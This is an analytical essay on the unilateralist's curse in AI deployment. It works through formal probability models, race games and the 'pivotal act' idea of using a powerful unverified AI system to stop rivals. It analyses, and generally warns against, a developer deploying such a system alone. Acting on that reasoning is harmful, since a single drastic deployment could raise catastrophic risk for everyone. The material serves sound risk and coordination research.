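# The Unilateralist's Curse in AI Deployment: When the Most Pessimistic Actor Decides

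## When any one developer could act alone

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful actions to be taken too often when several well-meaning actors judge independently and any one of them can act alone, because only one has to overestimate the action's benefits. It can arise with any action that affects everyone, from publishing a dangerous discovery to cooling the planet. Advanced AI may create such a situation. Suppose that five developers each have a powerful AI system whose safety nobody has verified. Any of them could deploy its system to stop the others, and later rivals, from building something worse, but the system might itself cause a catastrophe. All five think deployment has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Four of them think the chance without any deployment is 10%, so they decline. The fifth thinks it is 40%, so it deploys. If the four are right, the fifth has,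 in good faith, doubled the risk for everyone.

Deployment here is a *drastic act*, a large, hard-to-reverse step that one actor can take alone and that affects everyone. The developers disagree about the *default risk*, the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the drastic act. The fifth developer's step is also a *pivotal act*, a drastic act in which a developer uses a powerful AI system to prevent all others from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, uses the term in roughly this sense, for a large task that keeps other people from building an unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most mental work) that would destroy the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He does not recommend this, and offers it only as a rough measure of how powerful the system would have to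 be. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* recalls an earlier, wider definition, which covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and warns that people are tempted to stretch the term. The debate over whether one developer should act for everybody concerns the narrower sense.

### The winner's curse and its counterpart

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) introduced the idea of the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They call the five developers' position a *unilateralist situation*, in which each member of a group can take or block an action regardless of what the others think. Their analysis starts from the *winner's curse*, an older problem in auction theory.

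When several firms bid for a plot of land with an unknown amount of gravel under it, each has to estimate what the gravel is worth. The true value is about the same for all of them, but some estimates come out too high and others too low. Even if the average estimate is close to the truth, the highest bid wins, and it usually comes from the firm with the highest estimate. The winner therefore tends to be the firm that most overestimated the gravel's value, and it pays more than the land is worth. Extra bidders make this worse because a larger group is more likely to include a large overestimate.

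A similar selection takes place without an auction when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members want the common good, the action goes ahead if a single one thinks well enough of it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the earth by releasing sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and proceeds, and the global temperature falls by almost one degree. Everyone lives with that nation's mistake, whereas a bidder who overestimates the gravel loses its own money.

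The unilateralist's curse can arise even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues assume that members of a group are as likely to underestimate an act's value as to overestimate it. The group still leans towards action, because one overestimate is enough to bring about a harmful act, while a good act will probably still happen if one or two members underestimate it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about campaigners for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that share the same goals and each judge a hard question correctly nine times in ten. They have only about a 35% chance of avoiding a harmful step that any one of them could take. The problem is milder when the act is easy to undo, though the group still wastes effort on undoing it.

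The curse results from how actors decide, and groups can avoid it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* was written to correct the impression that it affects all agents. It affects the *naive actor*, who acts whenever its own estimate of the act's value is above zero. A prudent bidder for land asks what the land is likely to be worth given that every rival has bid less, and lowers its bid. A prudent developer can reason in the same way. Its choice matters only if it is *decisive*, that is, if no one else will act. If four other competent developers have considered the same question and declined, their refusals are evidence that the fifth has misjudged something.

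Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which actors in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The principle does not specify how they should do this.

It also covers the opposite situation, the *blocking case*, in which any one actor can stop an act, so good acts happen too rarely. One example is a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. Another would be a pause in AI development that is worth having only if all five developers join, because the developer that thinks least of the pause would decide whether it happens.

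### Error, incentive and values

A developer may also take a harmful action without having misjudged anything, because it has a private incentive to go ahead or wants something the others do not. From outside, these two cases can look the same as misjudgment, but a remedy that suits one of the three can be useless for another.

If the four are right, the fifth developer in the opening case made an error of judgment. Giving the others' estimates some weight in its decision would have helped. The five could have shared their data and reasoning, or the fifth could have deferred to the rest. They could also have voted, which would have based the decision on the middle estimate instead of the most favourable one. These measures work because the five developers want the same thing, so the fifth would hold back voluntarily if it were convinced that the default risk is 10%.

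Even with that sort of agreement, an incentive problem remains. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the probability that the system turns out well equals that team's safety level. Unlike the well-meaning nations above, the teams also care who wins. The model calls this "enmity", which runs from 0, where a team is indifferent to who succeeds, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

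Suppose there are five teams with full enmity, their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then settles at one fifth of full safety, and the probability of disaster is 80%. The probability falls to 50% with two teams, or to 60% with five teams and half the enmity. At zero enmity, every team takes full precautions and the danger disappears. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues draw from the model therefore aim to reduce competition through fewer teams, mergers, trust between rivals, and common aims. The unilateralist's curse, by contrast, persists even when all the actors share the same goal.

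Information also affects the two settings differently. In the five-team race, the probability of disaster rises from 80% to about 83% once the teams learn their own capabilities, or everybody's, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions. This is compatible with the advice to share information as a cure for the curse, since that advice concerns evidence about whether the act is a good idea, not about who is ahead. But developers who meet to exchange safety evidence may find it hard to do so without also revealing who is ahead.

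A race can even lead to an act that every participant agrees is harmful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the payoffs of going first and coming second when a catastrophe would strike both sides equally. Tan's equations can be illustrated with a prize worth 10, a deployment cost of 1, an even chance that the system is safe, and a catastrophe that costs each side 100. Going first is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 − 1 = −46, and coming second in a winner-takes-all race is worth −0.5 × 100 = −50. Both sides would be better off if nobody deployed, which is worth zero, yet each prefers going first to coming second. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, the payoffs become −496 and −500, and the advantage of going first is still 4 because both payoffs include the same expected loss from the catastrophe.

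A vote would not help much here unless it were binding, because both sides could sincerely vote against deployment and then deploy anyway. Tan's two remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and a rule that makes the winner share the prize, change the payoffs instead. If the loser received half of the prize, going first would be worth −48.5 and coming second −47.5, so there would be no reason to hurry. Neither remedy would correct the fifth developer's mistake about the default risk. Liability might deter it from deploying, but would deter a developer with a correct estimate just as much.

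Researchers disagree about how often real competition works this way. Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless, so waiting does not improve safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause, and finds that pausing becomes a state's best reply once catastrophic risk exceeds a threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also accepts that competition can push actors who value safety to deploy earlier, but argues that it need not always do so, since liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

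The remaining possibility is that the actors have different values. Two nations might agree on every forecast about a very powerful AI system and still want it to do different things, and more data about the system would not resolve that disagreement. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers this case. If the nations cannot agree on what policy a jointly owned system should follow, each may prefer to build its own, which could lead to an arms race that leaves both with less time for safety. A majority vote is also harder to justify here. It helps correct errors because the middle estimate tends to be near the truth, but when wishes conflict it simply lets the larger side prevail. The two nations need a bargain, and the paper proposes designing AI systems that are easier to own jointly, so that sharing one becomes more attractive than racing. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's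 curse* makes the general point that remedies for the curse do not reliably work when the actors lack shared goals.

In practice, the three reasons are hard to distinguish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) names all three for developers that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: inconsistent assessments of the risk, strategic advantage, and an ideological commitment to openness. Public justifications do not settle which reason applies. Some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council presumably serve national interests, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, and others may reflect a different estimate of what is good for the world, but the vetoing state often appeals to the common good either way. Attitudes to risk make the reasons still harder to distinguish, because two developers with identical forecasts may accept different chances of disaster, and the bolder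 one will act more often.

Tan describes a mixed case that matters particularly for AI, in which a developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. In the numerical case above, if it gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's 40%, the advantage of going first rises from 4 to 14. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". The premium grows in proportion to the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan presents this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but it differs from the original idea because the players also want the prize. The value of deployment also depends on who deploys, while Bostrom and colleagues assume that it is the same whoever acts. Nor does the case have to involve any error, since one of the two developers may really be safer. But if each believes that it is the safer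 one, at least one of them is making a mistake that an honest comparison might correct.

### Optimism about the act, pessimism about the world

Accounts of the curse usually make the decisive actor an optimist. For example, the one nation that releases aerosols thinks better of them than the other nineteen do. The fifth developer, however, is the most pessimistic of the five, with a default risk four times as high as its peers'. It is unsurprising that a pessimist is decisive when any one actor can block a plan, but the fifth developer is decisive because it acts.

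Yudkowsky's position shows how much risk someone may accept when they expect disaster by default. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that restraint by the powerful would only delay the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. Given this outlook, he writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who thought the default was fairly safe would find those odds unacceptable.

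Under the unilateralist's curse, the actor most optimistic about an act is the one that takes it. This can also be the most pessimistic actor, because an act's value is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it. The fifth developer rates the same dangerous act more highly because it expects a worse outcome without it.

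## The formal model: many judges and one act

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg model the curse mathematically. Suppose N actors could each take the same act, whose true value to the common good, V*, is positive if the act would help and negative if it would do harm. The actors don't know V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus its own error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors average zero and are independent, so knowing one actor's error wouldn't help predict another's.

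Suppose an act has V* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is as large as one typical error. An actor takes this act only if its error is above +1, which makes its estimate positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor has an 84.1% chance of correctly declining and a 15.9% chance of acting by mistake.

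The group avoids the harm only if every actor declines. Since the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.841 multiplied by itself once for each actor, or F(−V*)^N in general. The probability that somebody acts is the remainder:

P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The chance that all five actors judge the act correctly is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 0.422. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful act is therefore 57.8%, even though each judges it correctly 84% of the time.

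| Number of actors | Probability that someone acts, if V* = −1 | Average of the highest estimate, if V* = −1 | Probability that someone acts, if V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | −1.00 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | −0.44 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | +0.03 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | +0.16 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | +0.54 | 20.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | +0.87 | 36.9% |

The probability is 49.9% with four actors and passes 50% with five, though Bostrom and colleagues write that four are enough to pass 50%. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the probability keeps rising towards certainty as more actors join, unless the act is so harmful that no actor could misjudge it badly enough to think it good.

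The probability in the formula depends on the size of V* relative to the typical error. If the five actors' errors were twice as large, the probability would rise from 57.8% to 84.2%, and if they were half as large it would fall to 10.9%. This is one reason to expect a strong effect where the danger is a rare catastrophe. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that such disasters leave little data behind, so forecasts depend heavily on each forecaster's model and different actors reach very different views. A blog post also titled *The Unilateralist's Curse* describes four hypothetical AI organisations that put the chance of deployment killing everybody at 90%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and the last one deploys.

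The expected loss is the harm multiplied by the probability that someone causes it. At least one of five actors will almost certainly take an act with V* = −0.1 (95.4%), but the act does little harm. The expected loss peaks at about 0.58 when V* is close to −1, and falls to 0.22 at V* = −2. So in this model most of the damage comes from moderately harmful acts, which reasonable people could mistake for good ones. This result assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors rare. If they were more common, obviously terrible acts would contribute more.

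### The highest estimate decides

The curse can arise even when actors are unselfish and unbiased, because overestimates and underestimates of the same size affect the group differently. If an act's true value is −1, an actor that underestimates it by 1.5 declines, as it would have with an accurate estimate, but one that overestimates it by 1.5 acts, and the whole group is affected. As more actors are added, the average estimate stays near −1 but the highest estimate tends to rise.

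If all five actors overestimated the act's value by 0.5 on average, the probability of the harmful act would be 84.2%. If they underestimated it by 0.5, the probability would fall to 29.2%, but with twenty actors and the same bias it would be 74.9%. Social pressure against acting alone has the same effect as a pessimistic bias, because actors then need an estimate well above zero before they act. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to expect some optimism among the actors, which is that those who judged an initiative to be bad may never have developed the means to carry it out. Similarly, people who think powerful AI is too dangerous to deploy are less likely to build it, so the developers who face the choice may think better of deployment than the average expert does.

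The curse is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet considered a majority vote between two options by voters who satisfy simple conditions of competence and independence. If each voter is right more than half the time, larger juries make better decisions. If the five actors above vote, each with an 84.1% chance of being right, a majority supports the harmful act only when at least three of them err, which happens 3.1% of the time. When any one of them can act alone, the same five, with the same evidence, do the harm 57.8% of the time. Adding people makes harm less likely under majority voting but more likely when anyone can act alone.

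Bostrom and colleagues describe the theorem as a claim about the group's average estimate, while Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, define such theorems by the correctness of majority decisions. The difference matters little here, because a majority favours the act exactly when the middle estimate is above zero. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in both the average and the middle estimate, but not in the highest estimate.

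If the act is good, having more actors helps. When V* = +1, nobody acts only if all five underestimate the act by more than 1, which happens about 0.01% of the time. A single actor would miss it 15.9% of the time. Adding actors therefore reduces missed opportunities but increases harmful acts, and the overall effect depends on how common good and bad acts are.

Sandberg (2012), in *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message, compares the two effects for acts whose true values are random, centred on zero with the same spread as the errors. An actor who knew every true value would gain 0.40 per opportunity on average, while a single naive actor gains 0.28 and a group of five naive actors gains 0.21. Sandberg puts the single actor's shortfall at roughly half the group's, though it is nearer three fifths by these figures. With an unlimited number of actors, every act would go ahead, good or bad,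 and the average gain would be zero.

The result would be different if most of the acts considered were good. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far exceed the costs. This is consistent with the formula, which gives the probability of an act for any V* but does not specify how often V* is positive.

### When one refusal is enough

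The blocking case uses the same arithmetic with the signs reversed. Suppose that a pause in AI development would be worth +1, but only if all five developers join. Each has an 84.1% chance of recognising that the pause is good, so the probability that all five do is 42.2%, and the probability that at least one blocks it is 57.8%. With twenty developers, the probability that it is blocked rises to 96.8%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he remained in the underworld.

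Unanimity protects a group against bad joint acts. If the pause were worth −1, it would go ahead only if all five developers mistakenly judged it worthwhile, which is the same 1 in 10,000 chance as before. But unanimity also makes good pauses very fragile. If the pause still worked with any four of the five, it would take two refusals to stop it, and the probability that a good pause fails would drop from 57.8% to 18.1%.

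### How AI deployment departs from the model

The formula treats the actors' errors as independent, but AI developers probably share many of theirs. They read the same research, hire from the same small pool and use similar safety tests. Suppose that half the variance of each developer's error comes from a component they all share, while each developer is as reliable as before. For V* = −1, the probability of a harmful deployment falls from 57.8% to 41.4% with five developers, and from 96.8% to 65.4% with twenty. If the errors were identical, the probability would be 15.9% for any number of developers, because they would all make the same decision.

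Shared errors thus weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less reassuring. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. An action the guru favours then seems to have broad support, although that 90% contributes only one judgement. Similarly, if four developers decline to deploy because they all rely on the same flawed test, the fifth has much less evidence against deployment than four independent refusals would provide. Averaging estimates also helps less when errors are shared. The average of five estimates wrongly favours an act worth −1 only 1.3% of the time if the errors are independent, but 9.8% of the time if half the variance is shared. Developers could add to the problem by consulting similar AI systems about these decisions. *Will AI Make Everything More Correlated?* argues more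 generally that people can recover from an error in one source only if their other sources are not strongly correlated with it.

The number of developers able to take a drastic act is also uncertain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that only well-resourced states could build the first superintelligent system, one far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how a small lead in AI could compound into a much larger one, which might leave only one actor able to act for a time. The curse would not apply then, though that actor could still make mistakes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), by contrast, argues that a lack of money and hardware does not keep newcomers out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reached frontier-level reasoning with far more efficient training.

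Uncertainty about the number of developers lowers the probability of a harmful act. If there are equal odds of one developer or nine, the probability is 47.4%, compared with 57.8% for a known five, because going from five developers to nine adds less risk than going from five to one removes. Naive actors ignore how many others there are, so the uncertainty does not change their behaviour. It matters more to a developer that wants to correct for the curse, because it has to know whether the others have declined to deploy or have nothing to deploy. The blog post with the four AI organisations advises such a developer to ask how likely it is that others have the same capability.

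A mistake usually does less harm if it can be reversed. Armstrong argues that institutions often catch errors after the first step. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though many competitors might have rejected it, because later trials exist to detect the danger. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such protection is missing, in tail risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI is all three. A company can withdraw a faulty AI product hosted on its own servers, so the model exaggerates the danger of ordinary releases. But it can't recall a system whose trained parameters people have already downloaded, and a pivotal act would be even harder to undo.

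For irreversible acts the formula may understate the risk, because it describes a single round of decisions. A developer that declines this year can reconsider next year, but it cannot take back an act. If five developers judged the question afresh in each of four years, with new and independent errors every time, they would have twenty chances to make the mistake, and the probability of a harmful act would be 96.8%. In practice a developer's errors persist from year to year and its evidence improves, so the true figure would be lower, though still higher than for a single round.

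The least realistic assumption for AI is that the act has the same value whoever takes it. This assumption fits sulphate aerosols, which cool the planet in much the same way whichever nation releases them. But each AI developer would deploy its own system, which it knows better than its rivals do. If four developers decline, it may be because their own systems are unsafe, which is weak evidence about the fifth developer's system.

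Differences between bidders can change what a bidder learns from winning an auction. Chen and Nguyen (2026), in *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation*, study bidders with different preferences who each receive a noisy signal about an internet user's gender. If one bidder wants to reach men and the other women, a low bid from the rival suggests that the user is the kind the winner wants. Winning is then good news, which they call the "winner's bliss". They show that the winner's curse can reverse in a particular case with two bidders, but not that it often does.

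Suppose instead that the value of deployment varies between systems, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that each of the five developers estimates the value of its own system with the usual error. The probability that somebody deploys rises from 57.8% to 74.6%, but the average value of a deployment improves from −1 to −0.08, because developers with favourable estimates tend to have better systems. The expected loss, which is the product of the two, is only 0.06, compared with 0.58 in the original model.

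Now suppose that the systems are all equally dangerous and the developers only imagine differences between them. The chance of deployment is still 74.6%, but every deployment is worth −1, so the expected loss is 0.75. Whether the curse is weaker or stronger for AI therefore depends largely on whether a developer's confidence in its own system comes from knowledge or bias. The saviour premium that Tan describes rises when a developer believes its own system is safer, whether or not the belief is correct, so it does not distinguish between the two.

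## Why the one who acts may be the most pessimistic

Because an act's value is a difference, every judgement of it combines two forecasts:

value of the act = probability of survival with the act − probability of survival without it

"Survival" here means that no catastrophe happens, so the second term is one minus the default risk. In the opening case, four of the developers estimate that deployment lowers the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the fifth estimates that it raises the chance by 20.

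An actor can therefore overrate an act by thinking too well of the act, too badly of the world without it, or both. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who came to believe that he had done both. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and thereby set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both mistakes made speaking up look better than it was, the first by exaggerating the danger of staying silent and the second by understating the danger of speaking up.

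### How much of the error is pessimism

A developer's *optimism* is the amount by which it overestimates the chance of survival with the act, and its *pessimism* is the amount by which it underestimates the chance of survival without the act. Either can be negative. The developer overestimates the act's value by the sum of the two, and a naive developer takes a harmful act whenever this sum is larger than the harm. A developer with 0.25 of pessimism and no optimism therefore makes the same decision as one with 0.25 of optimism and no pessimism.

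The most favourable of several developers is the one with the largest sum. If the two kinds of error are independent and normally distributed, pessimism accounts on average for this share of its error:

share due to pessimism = var(default) / (var(default) + var(act))

Here var(default) is the variance (squared standard deviation) of the developers' errors about survival without the act, and var(act) is the variance of their errors about survival with it.

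The formula follows from a statistical result that *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020), a paper on fast database search, credits to David and Galambos. The result concerns several pairs of correlated, normally distributed numbers, from which the pair with the highest first number is selected. On average, the second number in that pair exceeds its mean by its standard deviation, times the correlation between the two numbers, times the number of standard deviations by which the first number exceeds its own mean.

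Let the first number be a developer's total error, with standard deviation σ, and the second its pessimism, with standard deviation σ_D. Because pessimism is one of two independent parts of the total, the correlation between them is σ_D/σ. If the most favourable developer's total error averages σ × m, its pessimism averages σ_D × (σ_D/σ) × m. Dividing its average pessimism by its average total error gives σ_D²/σ², the share above. Because m cancels out, adding developers makes the most favourable developer's average error larger without changing the share due to pessimism.

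If errors about the default are typically twice as large as errors about the act, pessimism accounts for four fifths of the selected error, not two thirds, because the errors are squared. In the opening case the developers agreed about the act, so var(act) was zero and pessimism accounted for all of the selected error. The default might be harder to estimate because a developer can test its own system, whereas the default depends on what rivals and governments do over several years. Measuring the two spreads requires surveys and track records.

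### An example with five developers

The figures in this example are made up for illustration. The true probability of survival is 0.80 if nobody acts and 0.60 if somebody does, so acting lowers it by 0.20. Five developers estimate both probabilities independently, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.141. The two variances are 0.02 each and add up to 0.04, so a developer's estimate of the difference has a standard deviation of 0.20. The harm therefore equals one standard deviation, as in the basic model's case of V* = −1, and at least one of the five again acts 58% of the time.

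The developer with the most favourable estimate of the five overrates the act by 1.16 standard deviations on average. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), a blog post, gives the exact formula for such averages, an integral that a computer has to evaluate. Chen and Tyler (1999) give an approximation that needs only a table of the normal curve and yields 1.17 for five draws. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the average error is 1.16 × 0.20, or 0.23. Because the two variances are equal, this error splits evenly into about 0.12 of pessimism about survival without the act and 0.12 of optimism about survival with it. This developer therefore estimates survival at about 0.68 without the act and 0.72 with it.

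Those averages include the 42% of cases in which even the most favourable developer declines to act. When that developer does act, its error is larger, about 0.32 on average, and it estimates the chance of survival at about 0.64 without the act and about 0.76 with it.

If the developers know their own systems well but the outside world badly, with standard deviations of 0.06 for the act and 0.19 for the default, the combined standard deviation is still about 0.20, so one of the five still acts about 58% of the time. But about nine tenths of the selected error is now pessimism about the default. When the most favourable developer acts, it estimates survival at about 0.51 without the act, against a true value of 0.80, and at about 0.63 with it, which is almost right. An auditor who examined only its safety case would find little to object to, because the mistake is in its forecast of what everybody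 else will do.

The normal curve is only an approximation here, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. With a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.19, it puts about 15% of the estimates of the default above 1. Real estimates would cluster below 1 and have a longer tail on the low side, since a developer can overestimate a true value of 0.80 by at most 0.20 but underestimate it by as much as 0.80. An exact calculation would therefore change the percentages and would probably make the selected developer look more pessimistic.

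### When the gloom extends to the developer's own system

So far we have assumed that a developer's view of the default is independent of its view of its own system, but the two will often go together. A developer that thinks powerful AI is very hard to control will expect rivals to fail, and should expect to fail as well.

If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.141 as before, a developer that underrates survival without the act tends to underrate survival with it too. Part of the error then cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference falls from 0.04 to 0.02, so the harm of 0.20 is 1.41 standard deviations instead of one. Each developer's chance of acting by mistake drops to 7.9%, and the chance that at least one of the five acts falls from 58% to about 34%. With perfect correlation, every developer would see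 the true difference and none would act.

*AGI Ruin* is pessimistic on both counts. Yudkowsky holds that no system strong enough for a pivotal act would be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone, and he compares running one to running a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively maintain the right design. He also thinks that developers must succeed on the first attempt at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Anyone who accepts all this has little reason to deploy a system that nobody has learned to control. This pessimism offers only limited protection, though, because a developer who puts survival at 2% without the act and 5% with it still expects to gain three percentage points by acting, and has little to lose because it already considers disaster nearly certain.

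The correlation can also be negative, when developers who distrust everybody else trust themselves. At a correlation of −0.5, the chance that one of the five developers acts rises to about 69%.

When uncertainty about the default is much larger than uncertainty about the act, and the two estimates are correlated, the developer likeliest to deploy can be slightly too pessimistic about its own system, because it is much more pessimistic about the alternative. With the same standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.06 and a correlation of 0.5, at least one of the five developers now acts about 46% of the time. On average, the developer most in favour of acting puts survival near 0.59 both with and without the act, while the true figure with the act is 0.60. Persuading every developer that AI is more dangerous than it had thought could therefore make deployment more or less likely, depending on which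 estimate fell more.

Models of an AI race between states give different answers to the same question. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, greater fear of AI favours restraint. Tan, whose own model reaches the opposite conclusion, discusses a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan explains the difference by saying that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while the players in his are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Fear of the technology restrains a developer that thinks its own restraint will make a difference, but fear of a rival can lead a developer to accelerate.

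### How fear of rivals feeds itself

So far the example has treated the probability of survival without the act as a fixed 0.80. But for any one developer, that probability depends partly on what the other four may do, and they are making the same calculation.

If five developers ignore each other and each has a 15.9% chance of acting by mistake, each faces a 49.9% chance that at least one of the other four acts. A developer that notices this should lower its default, the chance of survival it expects if it holds back, from 0.80 to 0.70. That chance is 0.80 if the others also hold back and 0.60 if one of them deploys an equally dangerous system, and the two cases are about equally likely.

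Acting therefore appears only 0.10 worse than not acting, while the typical error in judging the difference is still 0.20. A mistake half as large as before is enough to make a developer act. Each developer's chance of acting rises from 15.9% to about 31%, and the chance that at least one of the five acts rises from 58% to about 84%.

The others can follow the same reasoning. If each developer now acts 31% of the time, the chance that at least one of four rivals acts is 77%, the default falls to about 0.65, and the chance that somebody acts rises to 93%. Each further round of reasoning raises that last figure by less, until it settles near 96%. By then each developer is 92% confident that at least one of the others will act. Exchanging honest forecasts would not calm them, because the forecasts would be accurate.

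| Developers able to act | Chance that someone acts if each ignores its rivals | After one round of fearing rivals | Where the fear settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 40% | 56% | 69% |
| 4 | 50% | 72% | 89% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% | 96% |

In the five-developer case, the overall probability of survival would be 0.80 if all five held back. It falls to 0.68 when developers act on their separate errors, and to 0.61 when they also fear each other.

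*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a similar loop driven by competition instead of error. A developer that would be careful if its position were secure accepts more risk to gain or keep a lead. Its competitors then have reason to accept more risk too, which pushes the first developer further, until each must either tolerate more danger or leave the race. Both loops could easily occur at the same time.

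The fearful developers' reasoning is flawed, however. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, the chance of survival is 0.60 whether or not a given developer deploys first. Its choice matters only if no rival would deploy, and in that case the chance of survival is still 0.80 if it holds back. The likelihood that a rival will deploy reduces the harm a developer can expect to add by deploying, but it cannot make deploying beneficial.

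Fear of rivals justifies acting only if going first is better than going second. A developer may believe this because it thinks its own system is safer than the rival's. The calculation above implicitly allows for that belief. It keeps the typical error at 0.20, which lets developers misjudge how their system compares with a rival's about as badly as they misjudged the original question. If a developer instead assumed that the rival's system was exactly as safe as its own, the figure would stay at 58% however likely the rival was to act. An intermediate version gives the rival's system its true survival rate of 0.60 but lets the developer err about its own system and about a world in which nobody acts. The figures are then 78% after one round and about 95% in the end. An imagined difference between the systems is therefore enough to drive the loop.

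Tan's saviour premium lowers the smallest prize for which a developer would rather go first than second. Without the premium, that prize is the cost of deployment divided by the chance that the system is safe, which is 2 in the earlier numerical case. With the premium, it is −18, so the developer would rush to deploy even if winning were worth nothing to it, purely to keep the rival from going first.

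The other possible reason is the prize for building a friendly AI first, which is the ability to control all further development. The forum post *Claim*, which argues that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive a race, starts from a game between two equally capable agents. Each decides whether to push ahead with AI development. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and the status quo is worth 0. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60%, and a friendly AI is worth 1 to the agent that builds it and −0.5 to the other. Going ahead alone is worth −0.2, so neither agent would start if it were sure the other wouldn't. If one does start, the other gets −0.8 by staying out and, with an even chance of winning, −0.5 by joining in. An agent that expects its rival to start will therefore start too. Announcing a plan to control everyone else's AI gives the rival this expectation.

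### Who moves first

A developer can reconsider later, so its alternative to deploying is usually to wait. Its estimate of its rivals' speed therefore matters as much as its estimate of their safety.

For example, a developer might estimate a 60% chance of survival if it deploys now, 65% if it first spends another year on safety work, and only 40% if a rival deploys during that year. If it thinks the rival has a 10% chance of doing so, waiting gives a 62.5% chance of survival, so it waits. At 40%, waiting gives only 55%, so it deploys at once. The two options are equal at 20%. Among several developers with the same system and the same evidence about safety, the first to deploy will be the one that expects a rival to deploy soonest.

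That developer also gives up the most valuable part of the waiting period, if safety research has diminishing returns. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe system after a period of research τ is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. With λ at 0.5 a year, the chance is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 78% after three. A developer who deploys out of fear after one year instead of two lowers the chance of a safe system by 24 percentage points, while deploying after two years instead of three lowers it by only 15.

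When circumstances worsen for everyone, the developers' ranking by pessimism stays the same, but the most pessimistic one reaches its limit while the others still see plenty of reason to wait. For example, five developers might put the chance of survival without deployment at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and all put it at 0.60 with deployment. Each then lowers its estimate of survival without deployment by 0.05 a year as AI spreads. The most pessimistic developer reaches the point of acting after two years, when the middle one still thinks deployment would lower the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The middle one reaches that point after four years.

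Estimates also change with the news, and a developer that favours deployment even briefly can take an irreversible step. Suppose each of the five developers starts with the correct estimate of deployment's value, −0.20, and that its estimate then drifts at random, equally likely to rise or fall. Once the standard deviation of the drift reaches 0.20, the chance that a given developer favours deployment on that day is 15.9%, as in the worked example. The chance that it has favoured deployment on at least one day by then is about 32%, twice as high, because a random path that reaches zero is as likely to end above it as below it. For five independent developers, the chance of at least one such day is 85%. Many of those developers would have changed their minds again within weeks, so a required delay between deciding and deploying would help.

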